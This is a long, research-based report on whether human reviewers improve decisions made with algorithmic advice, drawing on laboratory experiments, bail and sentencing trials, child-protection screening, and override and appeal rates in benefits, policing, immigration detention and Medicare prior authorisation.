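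Some experiments suggest that people often use algorithmic advice better when they make their own judgment first. In one experiment by Green and Chen, people who made an estimate before seeing the algorithm's and then revised their own were more accurate than people who saw the algorithm's estimate first or not at all. Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked participants to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal and suggest a replacement. When the AI was wrong, those who had to answer before seeing its advice did better and followed it less, though some still accepted its mistakes.

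Buçinca and colleagues use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer, such as having to wait for the advice or ask for it. These steps reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations alone did, but participants rated the most effective designs worst. An agency that adopts one should expect its staff to dislike it and perhaps look for ways around it.

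*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found a larger drawback in an experiment comparing 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They gave an answer, usually received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The recommendations were wrong about half the time.

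In the easier rounds, the cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the cases where the AI disagreed with their first answer, compared with 9.0% for the public. They rejected a correct recommendation in 44.4% of these disagreements, compared with 45.1% for the public. The cadets were therefore less prone to automation bias but about as prone to algorithm aversion.

These percentages understate automation bias because they include disagreements in which the AI was right, where nobody could have followed wrong advice. When the researchers looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for factors such as age, sex and skill at the task, they estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. The percentages for aversion are also understated, because they include disagreements in which the AI was wrong. If the AI was right in about half of the disagreements, both groups rejected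 roughly nine in ten of its correct recommendations. They avoided most of the AI's mistakes largely because they seldom changed their minds.

Judging first can therefore raise the catch rate and still make decisions worse overall. Suppose caseworkers judging benefit claims on their own are right 77% of the time, the cadets' average score in the practice rounds, and keep their own answer in 90% of the cases where they disagree with the software. If the software is wrong in 500 of 10,000 cases, they will correct about 350 of its errors, a catch rate of about 70%. But they will also reverse nearly 2,000 correct outputs, so total errors will more than quadruple.

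The method makes most sense where reviewers are good at the task or have evidence that the software lacks. But it takes time, because reviewers have to work through each case from the beginning, and agencies often buy the software to save that time. An agency could limit the extra time by asking for a first judgement only in the most serious cases, or in a random sample to measure how often its reviewers and software disagree.

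### Explanations, training and accountability

Explanations are a popular remedy because they seem to give reviewers something to check. Participants in the Joint Research Centre's experiment received explanations and could see that the generic AI gave men better grades for being men, yet they followed it as often as the fair one. Because every group that received advice also received explanations, the experiment cannot show whether the explanations made any difference. Earlier research reviewed by Wilson and colleagues had mixed results. Explanations sometimes reduce reliance on wrong advice, depending on their type, and they are more useful when the task is hard. Kahn and colleagues cite evidence that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. They report that the most effective designs make people verify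 the output independently.

The main evidence for training comes from the West Point cadets, who study military technology and learn to work with AI. They also responded sensibly to information about reliability. They switched 8.5% of the time when the recommendation came from a source that had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6% of the time when the source was still being tested. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). If training explains why the cadets responded differently from the public, an agency could help its reviewers by teaching them about error rates and then telling them the software's actual rates.

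The comparison between West Point cadets and the public was not randomized. The cadets were better at the task from the start, scoring 77% in the practice rounds compared with the public's 52%. They also took part in 2025, whereas the public had done so in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The researchers adjusted for practice scores and background knowledge of AI, but they acknowledge that they cannot prove training was the cause. The cadets were better than the public at resisting wrong advice but no better at accepting correct advice.

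Holding people accountable for their decisions can also help. In an experiment with a simulated flight task, published in 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick found that participants made fewer automation-bias errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability for something else could have a different effect. The 13 participants interviewed by the Joint Research Centre after its own experiment saw their role as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge the employer's guidelines. Members of a fraud team judged by how many payments it stops could be similarly unwilling.

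The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they never learned whether their decisions were right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. The recommendation is reasonable, but the experiment did not test it.

### How an office differs from the laboratory

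The advice was wrong in a third of cases in the first experiment by Agudo and colleagues, and in about half at West Point. Software that a government uses for real decisions may be wrong far less often, which would make its errors harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

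Participants also handled very few cases. Depending on the experiment, they judged three defendants, four shortlists, ten aircraft, 12 pairs of applicants or 20 pupils, and the West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Some experiments imposed time limits, but none included a backlog that grew when someone stopped to read a file carefully. Even in these short sessions, some people paid little attention. Wilson and colleagues discarded 15% of their shortlists because participants had chosen the unqualified candidate.

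The rewards in these experiments were small and did not favor one kind of mistake over another, as incentives at work may. The Swiss students earned an average bonus of about six francs for accurate predictions, and the cadets received bonus points worth 0.1% of their course total just for completing the survey. In a benefits office, a caseworker who clears a claimant later caught cheating may have to explain herself to a manager, while one who approves a wrong flag may never hear about it. None of these experiments reproduced that imbalance, which could lead even people who are good at spotting errors to correct fewer of them.

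Laboratory experiments can also underestimate reviewers' ability. In both the Swiss and the Joint Research Centre experiments, participants had only the information the software had already used. They could not call an employer, question the applicant or draw on years of similar cases. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, a summary of their experiment, Sele and Chugunova (2024) say that the effect of human review probably depends on the reviewer's expertise, the software's reliability, and whether the reviewer can see and understand the information behind the recommendation.

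## Trials and natural experiments with officials making real decisions

Researchers have also studied judges, child-protection workers and admissions officers whose decisions affected real people. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) reviewed the research on criminal courts and concluded that algorithmic advice has had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing.

Most of these studies compare officials with and without an algorithm's advice, so they test the algorithm rather than human review. Courts do not let algorithms decide alone, but a few studies estimate how the algorithm would have done on its own, and their results conflict. Judges who could override the software outperformed it in a Wisconsin county but did worse than it in a large mid-Atlantic city.

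### Errors that nobody can see

A judge can learn whether releasing a defendant before trial was a mistake by seeing whether the defendant returns to court and stays out of trouble, but cannot learn whether jailing one was. Similarly, once child-protection workers remove a child from home, nobody can learn whether the child would have been safe there. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

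Testing a risk algorithm only on released defendants gives misleading results. Suppose judges jail some defendants with low risk scores because those defendants made threats that the score did not take into account. The algorithm will then look safer than it is, because the test leaves out people whose danger it missed.

Assigning the advice at random avoids much of the problem. Suppose a court gives judges a risk score in 1,000 randomly chosen cases and withholds it in another 1,000. Judges who see the score release 620 people who go on to behave well, and judges who don't see it release 600. The two groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released. Whatever that number is, the judges with the score must have imposed bail on about 20 fewer people who did not need it. Researchers can count the opposite mistake, releasing someone who then misses court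 or commits a crime, directly in both groups. Adding the two differences shows whether the score reduced errors, even though the total number of errors is unknown.

### The Dane County bail trial

Dane County, Wisconsin, ran the first randomised trial of an algorithmic risk score with real judges. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the Public Safety Assessment for people the police had arrested and jailed. The assessment uses age and criminal history to rate a person's risks of missing court and of being arrested again, each from 1 to 6, and to flag a raised risk of violent crime. A formula then combines the ratings with local policy to recommend either cash bail or a signature bond, a promise to return to court that requires no payment.

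In the trial reported in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), staff gave the judge a printout of the algorithm's scores and recommendation if the case number ended in an even digit, and withheld it otherwise. In every case, the judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. Lawyers sometimes added details about the person's job, family and ties to the area, which the algorithm did not use.

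Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed 1,891 cases, about 40% of the trial.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge's decision | Cases without the score | Cases with the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | Signature bond | 510 | 543 |
| Signature bond | Cash bail | 89 | 70 |
| Cash bail | Signature bond | 195 | 162 |
| Cash bail | Cash bail | 149 | 173 |
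| Total | | 943 | 948 |

Judges who saw the algorithm's recommendation departed from it in 24.5% of cases. Judges who did not see it reached a different decision in 30.1% of cases, so showing it to them raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points. The 75.5% agreement rate among judges who saw the recommendation could therefore make their reliance on it look heavier than it was, because they would have agreed with it about 70% of the time anyway.

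Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judges' overall error rate, or in either type of error, when they had the score. Judges imposed cash bail about as often with the score (26%) as without it (25%).

The algorithm would have done worse than the judges on its own. It never decided a case alone, so the researchers used the observed outcomes to calculate the best and worst results it could have had. Even at best, it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it, and the difference was particularly large for non-white arrestees. It would not have caught significantly more of the people who went on to miss court or commit crimes. The researchers also varied how bad an unnecessary cash bail was relative to a wrong release, from a hundredth as bad to a hundred times as bad, and the algorithm was not clearly better than the judges at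 any point in that range. They got similar results with Llama 3, a language model far weaker than those of 2026, which was also harsher than the judges.

This is some of the best evidence that a person with the power to override an algorithm can reduce harm. But part of the judges' advantage may come from the formula used to make the recommendations, which were for cash bail in 36% of cases. Each jurisdiction can set its own formula, so Dane County might have avoided some of the unnecessary bail by making its formula more lenient, without relying on judges to override it.

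*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for all 30 months. The score noticeably changed some decisions. Among people rated 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the share who got a signature bond was 45% with the score and 58% without it. Most of that difference came from bail of $500 or less, which rose from 19% without the score to 30% with it. But the rearrest rate for the whole trial was 28% with the score and 27% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Missed court dates, days in jail and racial disparities did not change significantly either.

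Griffin and colleagues offer two tentative explanations: the scores did not separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, and bail rarely changed how people behaved. They estimate that only about 5% of arrestees would misbehave on a signature bond but not under a stricter bail decision. If so, even a perfect reviewer could have prevented little crime, although she could still have spared people unnecessary bail.

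The score may have made decisions more consistent. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System* (Greiner, Halen and colleagues, 2020) found that, in the first year's data, the type and amount of bail varied less when judges saw the score. Imai and colleagues found weaker signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men, which would widen an existing gender gap.

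In the memo *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, Clark-Bernhardt (2019) announced that the county's judges would receive the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020, four years before the final report.

Risk scores look better in studies without random assignment. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2019 analysis by Jodi Viljoen and colleagues that pooled 22 such studies. The odds of being locked up were 37% lower where officials used a risk tool, and the odds of reoffending were 15% lower. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. Courts that adopt a risk score are often trying to jail fewer people in other ways too. Dane County, for example, also introduced text-message reminders of court dates and replaced some arrests with citations, but these changes affected both groups in its trial.

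### Judges whose overrides help and judges whose overrides hurt

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines 37,855 bail cases in a mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The 62 judges received a risk report on each defendant with a recommendation to release or detain, which they could override for any reason. They overrode it in 18% of cases, rejecting 54% of recommendations to detain and 12% of recommendations to release. These shares are close to those in Dane County, where judges who saw the score rejected 48% of recommendations for cash bail and 11% of those for a signature bond.

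In the mid-Atlantic city, slightly more than half of the overrides were the kind Green criticises, in which judges reject a recommendation to release someone. In Dane County, by contrast, 70% of the overrides made the outcome more lenient.

The advice was not randomised, so the researchers relied on defendants coming before whichever judge was on shift. Some judges released nearly everyone with a low risk score, and the researchers used the behaviour of those defendants to estimate what would have happened if the algorithm had made every decision. They compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge could not look worse simply by being more lenient. For example, they compared a judge who released 80% of defendants with an algorithm that released the 80% with the lowest risk scores.

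On average, the rate at which released defendants missed court or were arrested for a new crime was 2.4 percentage points (15%) higher than it would have been under the algorithm. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have told the two groups apart by counting overrides alone. The groups differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The risk report included details such as a defendant's address and warnings from the officer who prepared it. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicted little. They also jailed more low-risk defendants after another defendant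 from one of their cases was arrested for a serious violent crime.

In a survey, the better judges said they paid more attention to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones said they put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The better judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. This evidence is only suggestive because the estimates of individual judges' skill were too imprecise to be reliable.

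Judges did better than the algorithm in Dane County but usually did worse in this city, probably for two reasons. First, the Dane County comparison included the effect of the algorithm's harsher formula, whereas Angelova and colleagues removed differences in harshness by holding the release rate constant. Second, the city's algorithm was better, so its judges had fewer errors to correct. Its developers had built and tested it on local defendants, and it predicted misconduct almost as well as more sophisticated machine-learning models.

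Most of the city's judges also had little chance to learn anything new about a defendant. They usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions.

Putting more pressure on reviewers may change their decisions without improving them. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that just before a re-election vote, judges were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. They returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed. Laboratory participants made fewer errors when they were accountable for accuracy, but elected judges may worry more about news coverage of a single release than about their overall accuracy.

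### Leniency for some defendants but not others

Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied risk scores in felony sentencing in Virginia, where legislators wanted judges to send fewer low-risk offenders to prison. According to Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, the scores led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter sentences to people with low ones. But judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and used the scores less over time. The expected improvement in public safety did not happen.

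It is hard to say whether the leniency towards young people was a mistake, because a judge may see youth as a reason for mercy even though the algorithm treated it as a sign of risk. Bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city could legally consider only the risk of misconduct, but sentencing judges may pursue several aims. A reviewer who departs from a prediction may therefore understand it but have a different goal.

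Race is harder to justify as a reason for an override. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges departed from the recommendations towards longer sentences for Black defendants. The judges also departed from them according to defendants' age, marital status and employment, generally towards leniency.

Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the algorithm's advice on who to keep out of prison. In the simulation, fewer people went to prison, sentences were shorter and reoffending was slightly higher. The simulation only partly deals with selective labels, because it assumes that people the judges imprisoned would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. If the judges had noticed real signs of danger that the score missed, reoffending would have risen by more than the simulation estimated.

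Alex Albright's research on bail in Kentucky shows how the same advice can help one group more than another. Judges there had previously seen risk scores without recommendations. In June 2011, they began to receive recommendations for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off, according to Plausibly Exogenous' *Algorithmic Help* (2023), a newsletter summary of Albright's later work. The state intended the change to make bail more lenient.

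Albright found that judges overrode the lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) summarises the results: racial disparities in release grew, and the total number of releases did not rise. This selective adherence could arise even if the algorithm treated both groups the same, so an impact assessment that tested only the recommendations for bias would not have detected it.

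### Child protection in Allegheny County

Call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, use a risk score to help decide which reports of child abuse or neglect the county should investigate. A software fault once gave some families the wrong score. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova examined how the screeners responded. The researchers could work out which scores were wrong, so they could study human review without waiting to see what happened to the children.

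Lee and colleagues report that the screeners were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even though an override could require a supervisor's approval. This is close to a direct test of what human review is for, because it shows that the screeners could tell wrong scores from right ones at least some of the time. However, a software fault may be easier to spot than an ordinary error, because a very high score for a family with no history of trouble looks odd, while most mistaken predictions look plausible.

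Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions with those the algorithm would have made alone. The gap between investigation rates for reports about Black and white children was 9% with the screeners' decisions, compared with 20% if the algorithm had decided alone. Screeners could narrow the gap either by sparing families needless investigations or by missing children in danger, so a smaller gap alone does not show that their decisions were better.

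Human judgement probably looks better here than in the bail studies because the screeners had useful information of their own. They heard what the caller alleged, while the score came from government records. In a study of student advising at Georgia State University, Kara Schechtman and colleagues similarly estimated that advisers had plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two thirds of their interventions.

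Angelova and colleagues tested whether a judge's overrides, taken together, led to better predictions than the algorithm's, while De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether staff resisted faulty scores. The second standard is easier to meet, because a screener who resists faulty scores could still make the county's decisions worse by overriding too many correct ones.

The economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills ran a randomised trial of a risk tool in child protection. Like the Dane County trial, it compares workers' decisions with and without a tool, so it does not measure what human review adds to the tool.

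### Admissions officers and two conflicting scores

Lee and colleagues tested whether arbitrary differences between algorithms affect the decisions of experienced staff at a highly selective American university, which received 19,545 applications in the 2022 regular admissions round. They trained two models to predict whether the university would admit an applicant, one on a single earlier year of applications and the other on two. The models were about equally accurate overall, but they gave different scores, on a scale of 1 to 10, to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the admissions officers would see.

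Showing admissions officers the higher of two models' scores for an applicant raised the applicant's chance of admission by an estimated 0.42 percentage points (standard error 0.33), so the effect could easily be zero. The effect did not grow consistently as the models disagreed more. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions did not depend much on which model the university used.

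The university's low admission rate makes this result less reassuring. The data rule out effects larger than about one percentage point, but the university admitted only about 4% of the applicants on whom the models disagreed, so a one-point effect would have raised their chances by about a quarter.

It is also unclear why the officers were hard to sway. They may have ignored the score, or they may have used it but sensibly given little weight to small differences. Either would protect applicants from arbitrary scores, but officers who ignored the score would also gain nothing from an accurate one. The university presented the score as a rough guide to which applications deserved attention, not as a recommendation, and the officers also had essays and recommendation letters to read. A caseworker who sees "high risk of fraud" beside a claimant's name may find that label harder to set aside.

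### What these studies imply about adding a reviewer

Judges in Dane County made about as many errors with the score as without it, so human review of the algorithm mostly meant that judges decided much as they had before. That reduced harm only if the judges were already better than the algorithm. Reviewers can improve on an algorithm only if they override it mainly when it is wrong. The best judges in the mid-Atlantic city did this, but most did not.

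Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find no sign in the court studies that judges rely too much on algorithms, and they cite Virginia, where the influence of the scores declined. This should ease fears about automation bias in courtrooms, but it may not apply to benefits offices, because judges expect to make their own decisions and have the legal authority to do so. Lee and colleagues caution that people may respond very differently to an algorithm where they lack expertise or discretion, or where their employer rewards them for following it.

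The studies give some support to limiting discretion rather than granting it fully or removing it. Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of the judges in another set of bail cases made systematic mistakes when predicting misconduct. Using an algorithm only for the decisions where those mistakes occurred was better than leaving every decision to the judges. Whether it was also better to use an algorithm for every decision depended on the weight given to different kinds of error. Angelova and colleagues suggest teaching reviewers to use the information that the best judges rely on, and restricting overrides by those who cannot learn to do so.

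A benefits agency could test human review more directly than a court can, because it can often find out whether a flag was right. It could send a random half of its fraud flags to caseworkers and leave the other half unreviewed. Investigators who did not know which flags had been reviewed could check a sample from each half, including claims the caseworkers had cleared, against bank and payroll records. If the agency kept paying everyone until the investigators finished, no claimant would lose money before it could estimate how many wrongful stops its caseworkers would have prevented and how many real frauds they would have let through.

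## How often reviewers override and appeals reverse decisions

Few agencies have run trials to measure what their reviewers add. Many count how often staff override the software, and some count how often people appeal and win.

### One override rate, two different offices

Suppose two benefits offices each handle 10,000 software recommendations a year. In each office, reviewers override 100 (1%), and 72 of those overrides are correct. The offices differ only in how often the software is wrong.

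| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 80 | 2,000 |
| Errors corrected | 72 | 72 |
| Errors added | 28 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3.6% |
| Errors left | 36 | 1,956 |

Both offices would report the same override rate, even though reviewers in Office A catch nearly every error and those in Office B miss almost all of them. To tell the offices apart, someone has to recheck the recommendations that reviewers accepted. A random sample of 500 accepted recommendations would probably contain no errors in Office A and about 97 in Office B.

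Reviewers cannot have corrected more outputs than they overrode. If the software is wrong in 20% of cases and reviewers override 1% of all outputs, they have corrected at most 5% of its errors.

A high override rate does not prove that review is good either. US federal probation officers can override the risk category that a scoring tool gives to the people they supervise. Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues found in *Risk Assessment Overrides* that these overrides did not improve the predictions. The better and weaker bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their algorithm about equally often.

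### Job seekers in Poland

Advisers in Poland's employment offices changed the category that software gave a job seeker in fewer than one in 100 cases, according to *Profiling the Unemployed in Poland* (2015), a report by Jędrzej Niklas and two colleagues. Heavy workloads and pressure from managers were part of the reason, and some advisers believed the computer was more objective than they were.

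The stakes were highest for people in the lowest category. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the system put about a third of unemployed people in this category, as lacking "employment potential", which formally excluded them from most employment programmes. Even if every override had moved someone out of the category, review would have helped only about 3% of the people in it. It is hard to say how many people in the category the software had misjudged, because those without access to training could not show that it would have helped them.

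Mazur also compared the algorithm with the law it was supposed to apply and found discrepancies that reflected political decisions and went far beyond technical adaptation. An adviser comparing one client's answers with that client's profile would have had little chance of noticing some of these problems. Poland abolished the profiling in 2019, after the country's ombudsman challenged it and the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against its legal basis.

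### Police and prison scores in Spain

Spanish police use a system called VioGén to estimate the risk that a violent partner will attack again. An officer answers 35 yes-or-no questions about the case, and the resulting score helps determine how much protection the woman gets. Officers can raise the score if they think she is in greater danger.

Reviewers seldom override decisions. Eticas (2024), a Spanish organisation that audits algorithms, examined VioGén without access to the police's data. In a text reproduced by the AI Incident Database, it says that officers raise the score in only 5% of cases, and less often when they feel overworked. It also warns that women could get different scores depending on who takes their report, unless officers have clear instructions on when to intervene.

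Women are not safer when the police are busy, so a lower override rate at those times would mean that officers were missing cases they would otherwise have corrected. But the evidence for this workload effect is thin. Spain's interior ministry replied, in an article that the AI Incident Database also carries, that Eticas had relied on 31 interviews, while the police had made more than five million risk evaluations since 2007. Thirty-one interviews cannot establish an error rate, but the ministry had refused Eticas access to databases that might have helped.

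In 2022, Lobna Hemid told police in Madrid that her husband regularly punched and kicked her. The VioGén algorithm rated her risk as low, the officers accepted the rating, and she went home. Her husband later killed her. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024), which republished a New York Times investigation, reports that 55 of the 98 women in a judicial review of killings had VioGén scores of low or negligible risk. Police had assessed all 98 with the system before they were killed.

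If 85% of all women who go to the police get one of those two scores, but only 56% of the women killed had one, then the software does separate higher from lower risk. It would still give many women in danger a reassuring score, and an officer's judgement is most needed in those cases. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* notes that few police officers have training in gender-based violence and that some rely on the software blindly, but also that hardly any of the system's critics think women would be better off without it. The government has since changed the programme, according to Spain in English's *Spain overhauls ‘VioGén’ programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025).

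Prison staff in Catalonia also rarely disagree with the RisCanvi algorithm. It rates prisoners on 43 risk factors, and its ratings inform parole decisions. AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* says that staff make the final decision, but that their assessment matches the algorithm's in the great majority of cases. The newspaper La Vanguardia reported in 2021 that staff disagreed with it about 3% of the time.

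Catalonia's justice department told the newspaper Ara that RisCanvi's "level of success" is between 75% and 80%. Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents* reports that the department also cited a 2023 external audit, which judged the predictions robust and comparable to those of similar tools abroad. If the figure means that 20% to 25% of ratings are wrong, staff who override 3% of ratings can have corrected at most about one error in seven. But the figure may measure how well the tool ranks prisoners by risk, in which case it doesn't show how many ratings are wrong.

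Data on what prisoners did later are scarce. Eticas cites an official study that included 410 prisoners who received temporary release in 2010 and had a full RisCanvi evaluation. Of those rated at medium or high risk of violence, 42.7% did not reoffend. This figure is not an error rate, because a person with a 57% chance of reoffending is a high risk but will still often not reoffend.

Staff may also agree with RisCanvi because it helps them. *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment* (Portela, Castillo and colleagues, 2024) tested a machine-learning version on lay people, students and professionals, including some who use RisCanvi at work. Participants predicted more accurately with its support. The professionals did not want a fully automated system but saw value in using an algorithm to double-check difficult cases.

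Override counts can also miss some of the influence staff have. A police officer who thinks a woman is in danger can answer "yes" to a doubtful VioGén question, which may raise the score before there is anything to override, and an officer who doubts her story can answer "no", which may lower it. Neither answer would count toward the 5% override rate.

### Immigration detention in the United States

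Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports migrants, has used a risk classification tool since 2012. The tool is used to assess whether a person is likely to flee or endanger the public, and was meant partly to limit detention. Koulish and Evans (2022), who obtained ICE's data through freedom-of-information requests, describe the tool's history as one of "manipulation, subversion, and bias".

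Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically recommends detention* cites a 2015 government review, which found that officers overrode nearly 22% of the software's decisions in the first year. The rate fell to 7.6% after ICE changed the algorithm in 2014.

That fall came from changes to the software rather than growing trust in it. *The human factor*, a study of how ICE officers and supervisors used the tool, argues that the circumstances they worked in also affected how ICE edited the algorithm, and that the results reflect the agents' own political preferences. An agency can lower its override rate by making the software agree with its staff, but the override record will then no longer show any mistakes that the staff and the software share.

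In 2017, ICE went further and stopped the tool from ever recommending release. Hausman's *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* compared decisions just before and after this sudden change. The share of people whom ICE released fell from around 10% to around 5%. According to *Risk Assessment as Policy*, an extract from the same article, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases after the change and referred cases to a supervisor two-thirds less often. Officers became only slightly more likely to override a recommendation to detain, and when they ordered a release, supervisors overruled them more often than before.

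The migrants in custody probably did not become much more dangerous when ICE changed the tool, so officers who judged each case independently would have kept releasing about 10% of them by overriding the tool more often. Officers may have followed the tool because they saw the change as an order from above, rather than because they trusted the software, and supervisors seem to have enforced it as an order. Either way, human review did little to protect people from a tool that ICE had deliberately made harsher.

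Overrides were even rarer in more recent figures. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises an inspector general's report on fiscal years 2022 and 2023, when the tool recommended detaining 339,478 people and ICE released 11,754 of them, or about 3.5%. The inspector general examined 266 of those releases and found that officers and supervisors had not sufficiently justified 190 (71%), so nobody can tell which of these corrected a mistake. The sample included only people ICE had released, so it could not show whether the agency had detained others needlessly.

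### Appeals against Medicare Advantage insurers

Appeals add a second check after the decision, and the person who starts one has a reason to look for the error. Some of the best data come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional, government-run Medicare. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning a doctor must get the insurer's approval before a treatment.

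According to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, insurers denied 4.1 million requests that year, or 7.7%. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, up from 7.5% in 2019, and insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials. That is roughly 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals.

Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* cites a 2018 report by the health department's inspector general, which found that 75% of appeals succeeded between 2014 and 2016, though people appealed only about 1% of denials. 1310 WIBA's *Insurer Denials Rise In Medicare Advantage, Medicaid, And Obamacare Plans* (2026) reports a KFF analysis of a different set of requests, in which insurers in three kinds of plan denied 12% to 18% of standard requests in 2025.

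The share of appeals that succeed, four in five, overstates how often denials are wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some win because the doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. The inspector general got a better estimate in 2022 by having experts re-examine a random sample of denials from one week in June 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed. The experts found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules.

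If the same share applied in 2024, insurers wrongly denied about 530,000 requests. Appeals could have corrected at most 380,000 of these, and probably far fewer, since some reversals must have followed the submission of new documents. The estimate is rough because the data come from different years, but it suggests that most denials follow the rules and that appeals leave many wrongful ones uncorrected.

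These figures also do not show how often an algorithm was involved, because they do not separate denials that relied on software from the rest. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* notes that insurers have faced investigations and lawsuits over their use of algorithms to deny care after a hospital stay. In a 2023 lawsuit, patients accused UnitedHealth of using software with a 90% error rate, a figure they took from the share of denials reversed on appeal. For the reasons above, such a figure could greatly overstate how often the software is wrong.

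### WISeR: a doctor must review every denial

Traditional Medicare has seldom required prior authorisation. In January 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year trial called WISeR in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there must seek advance approval for a list of services that CMS considers prone to waste or fraud, such as steroid injections for back pain. Six private companies use AI to help check the requests, and a clinician must review every denial.

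The only public figures on what that review changes come from Texas. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* reports that Cohere Health, the company in charge there, approved about 62% of requests at first and 84% after physicians reviewed them. Physicians therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that had failed the first check, or 58%. That override rate is far higher than any in Poland, in Spain or at ICE.

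The comparison overstates how often WISeR's reviewers override the first check if that check only sorts requests into "approve" and "ask a doctor", because a physician who approves a request in the second group is not overruling anything. Physicians may also have received further documents. Still, if the first check had decided alone, it would have refused more than twice as many requests. It is unknown whether the physicians were right about the 16% they refused.

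Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* notes that the 84% approval rate is lower than Medicare Advantage's, which often exceeds 90%, and that figures from one state's first months may not be representative. But Medicare Advantage is an imperfect comparison because its insurers require approval for many more kinds of care. In 2024, before WISeR, traditional Medicare required approval for only a short list of services and approved about 77% of those requests.

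Other companies denied more. EFF, the digital-rights group that sued CMS for the trial's records, found that two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One of them, Virtix Health in Washington, denied more requests than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions". If a clinician reviewed each of Virtix's denials, as the rules require, the review did not prevent a pattern that concerned the agency.

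The companies have a financial reason to deny requests because they are paid a share of the savings from "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to the Government Accountability Office, the auditor of the US Congress. A company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal, but this would happen in only about 9% of denials if patients appealed and won at the same rates as in Medicare Advantage. Low scores for accuracy and speed also reduce a company's pay, but only by 5% to 10%, according to EFF.

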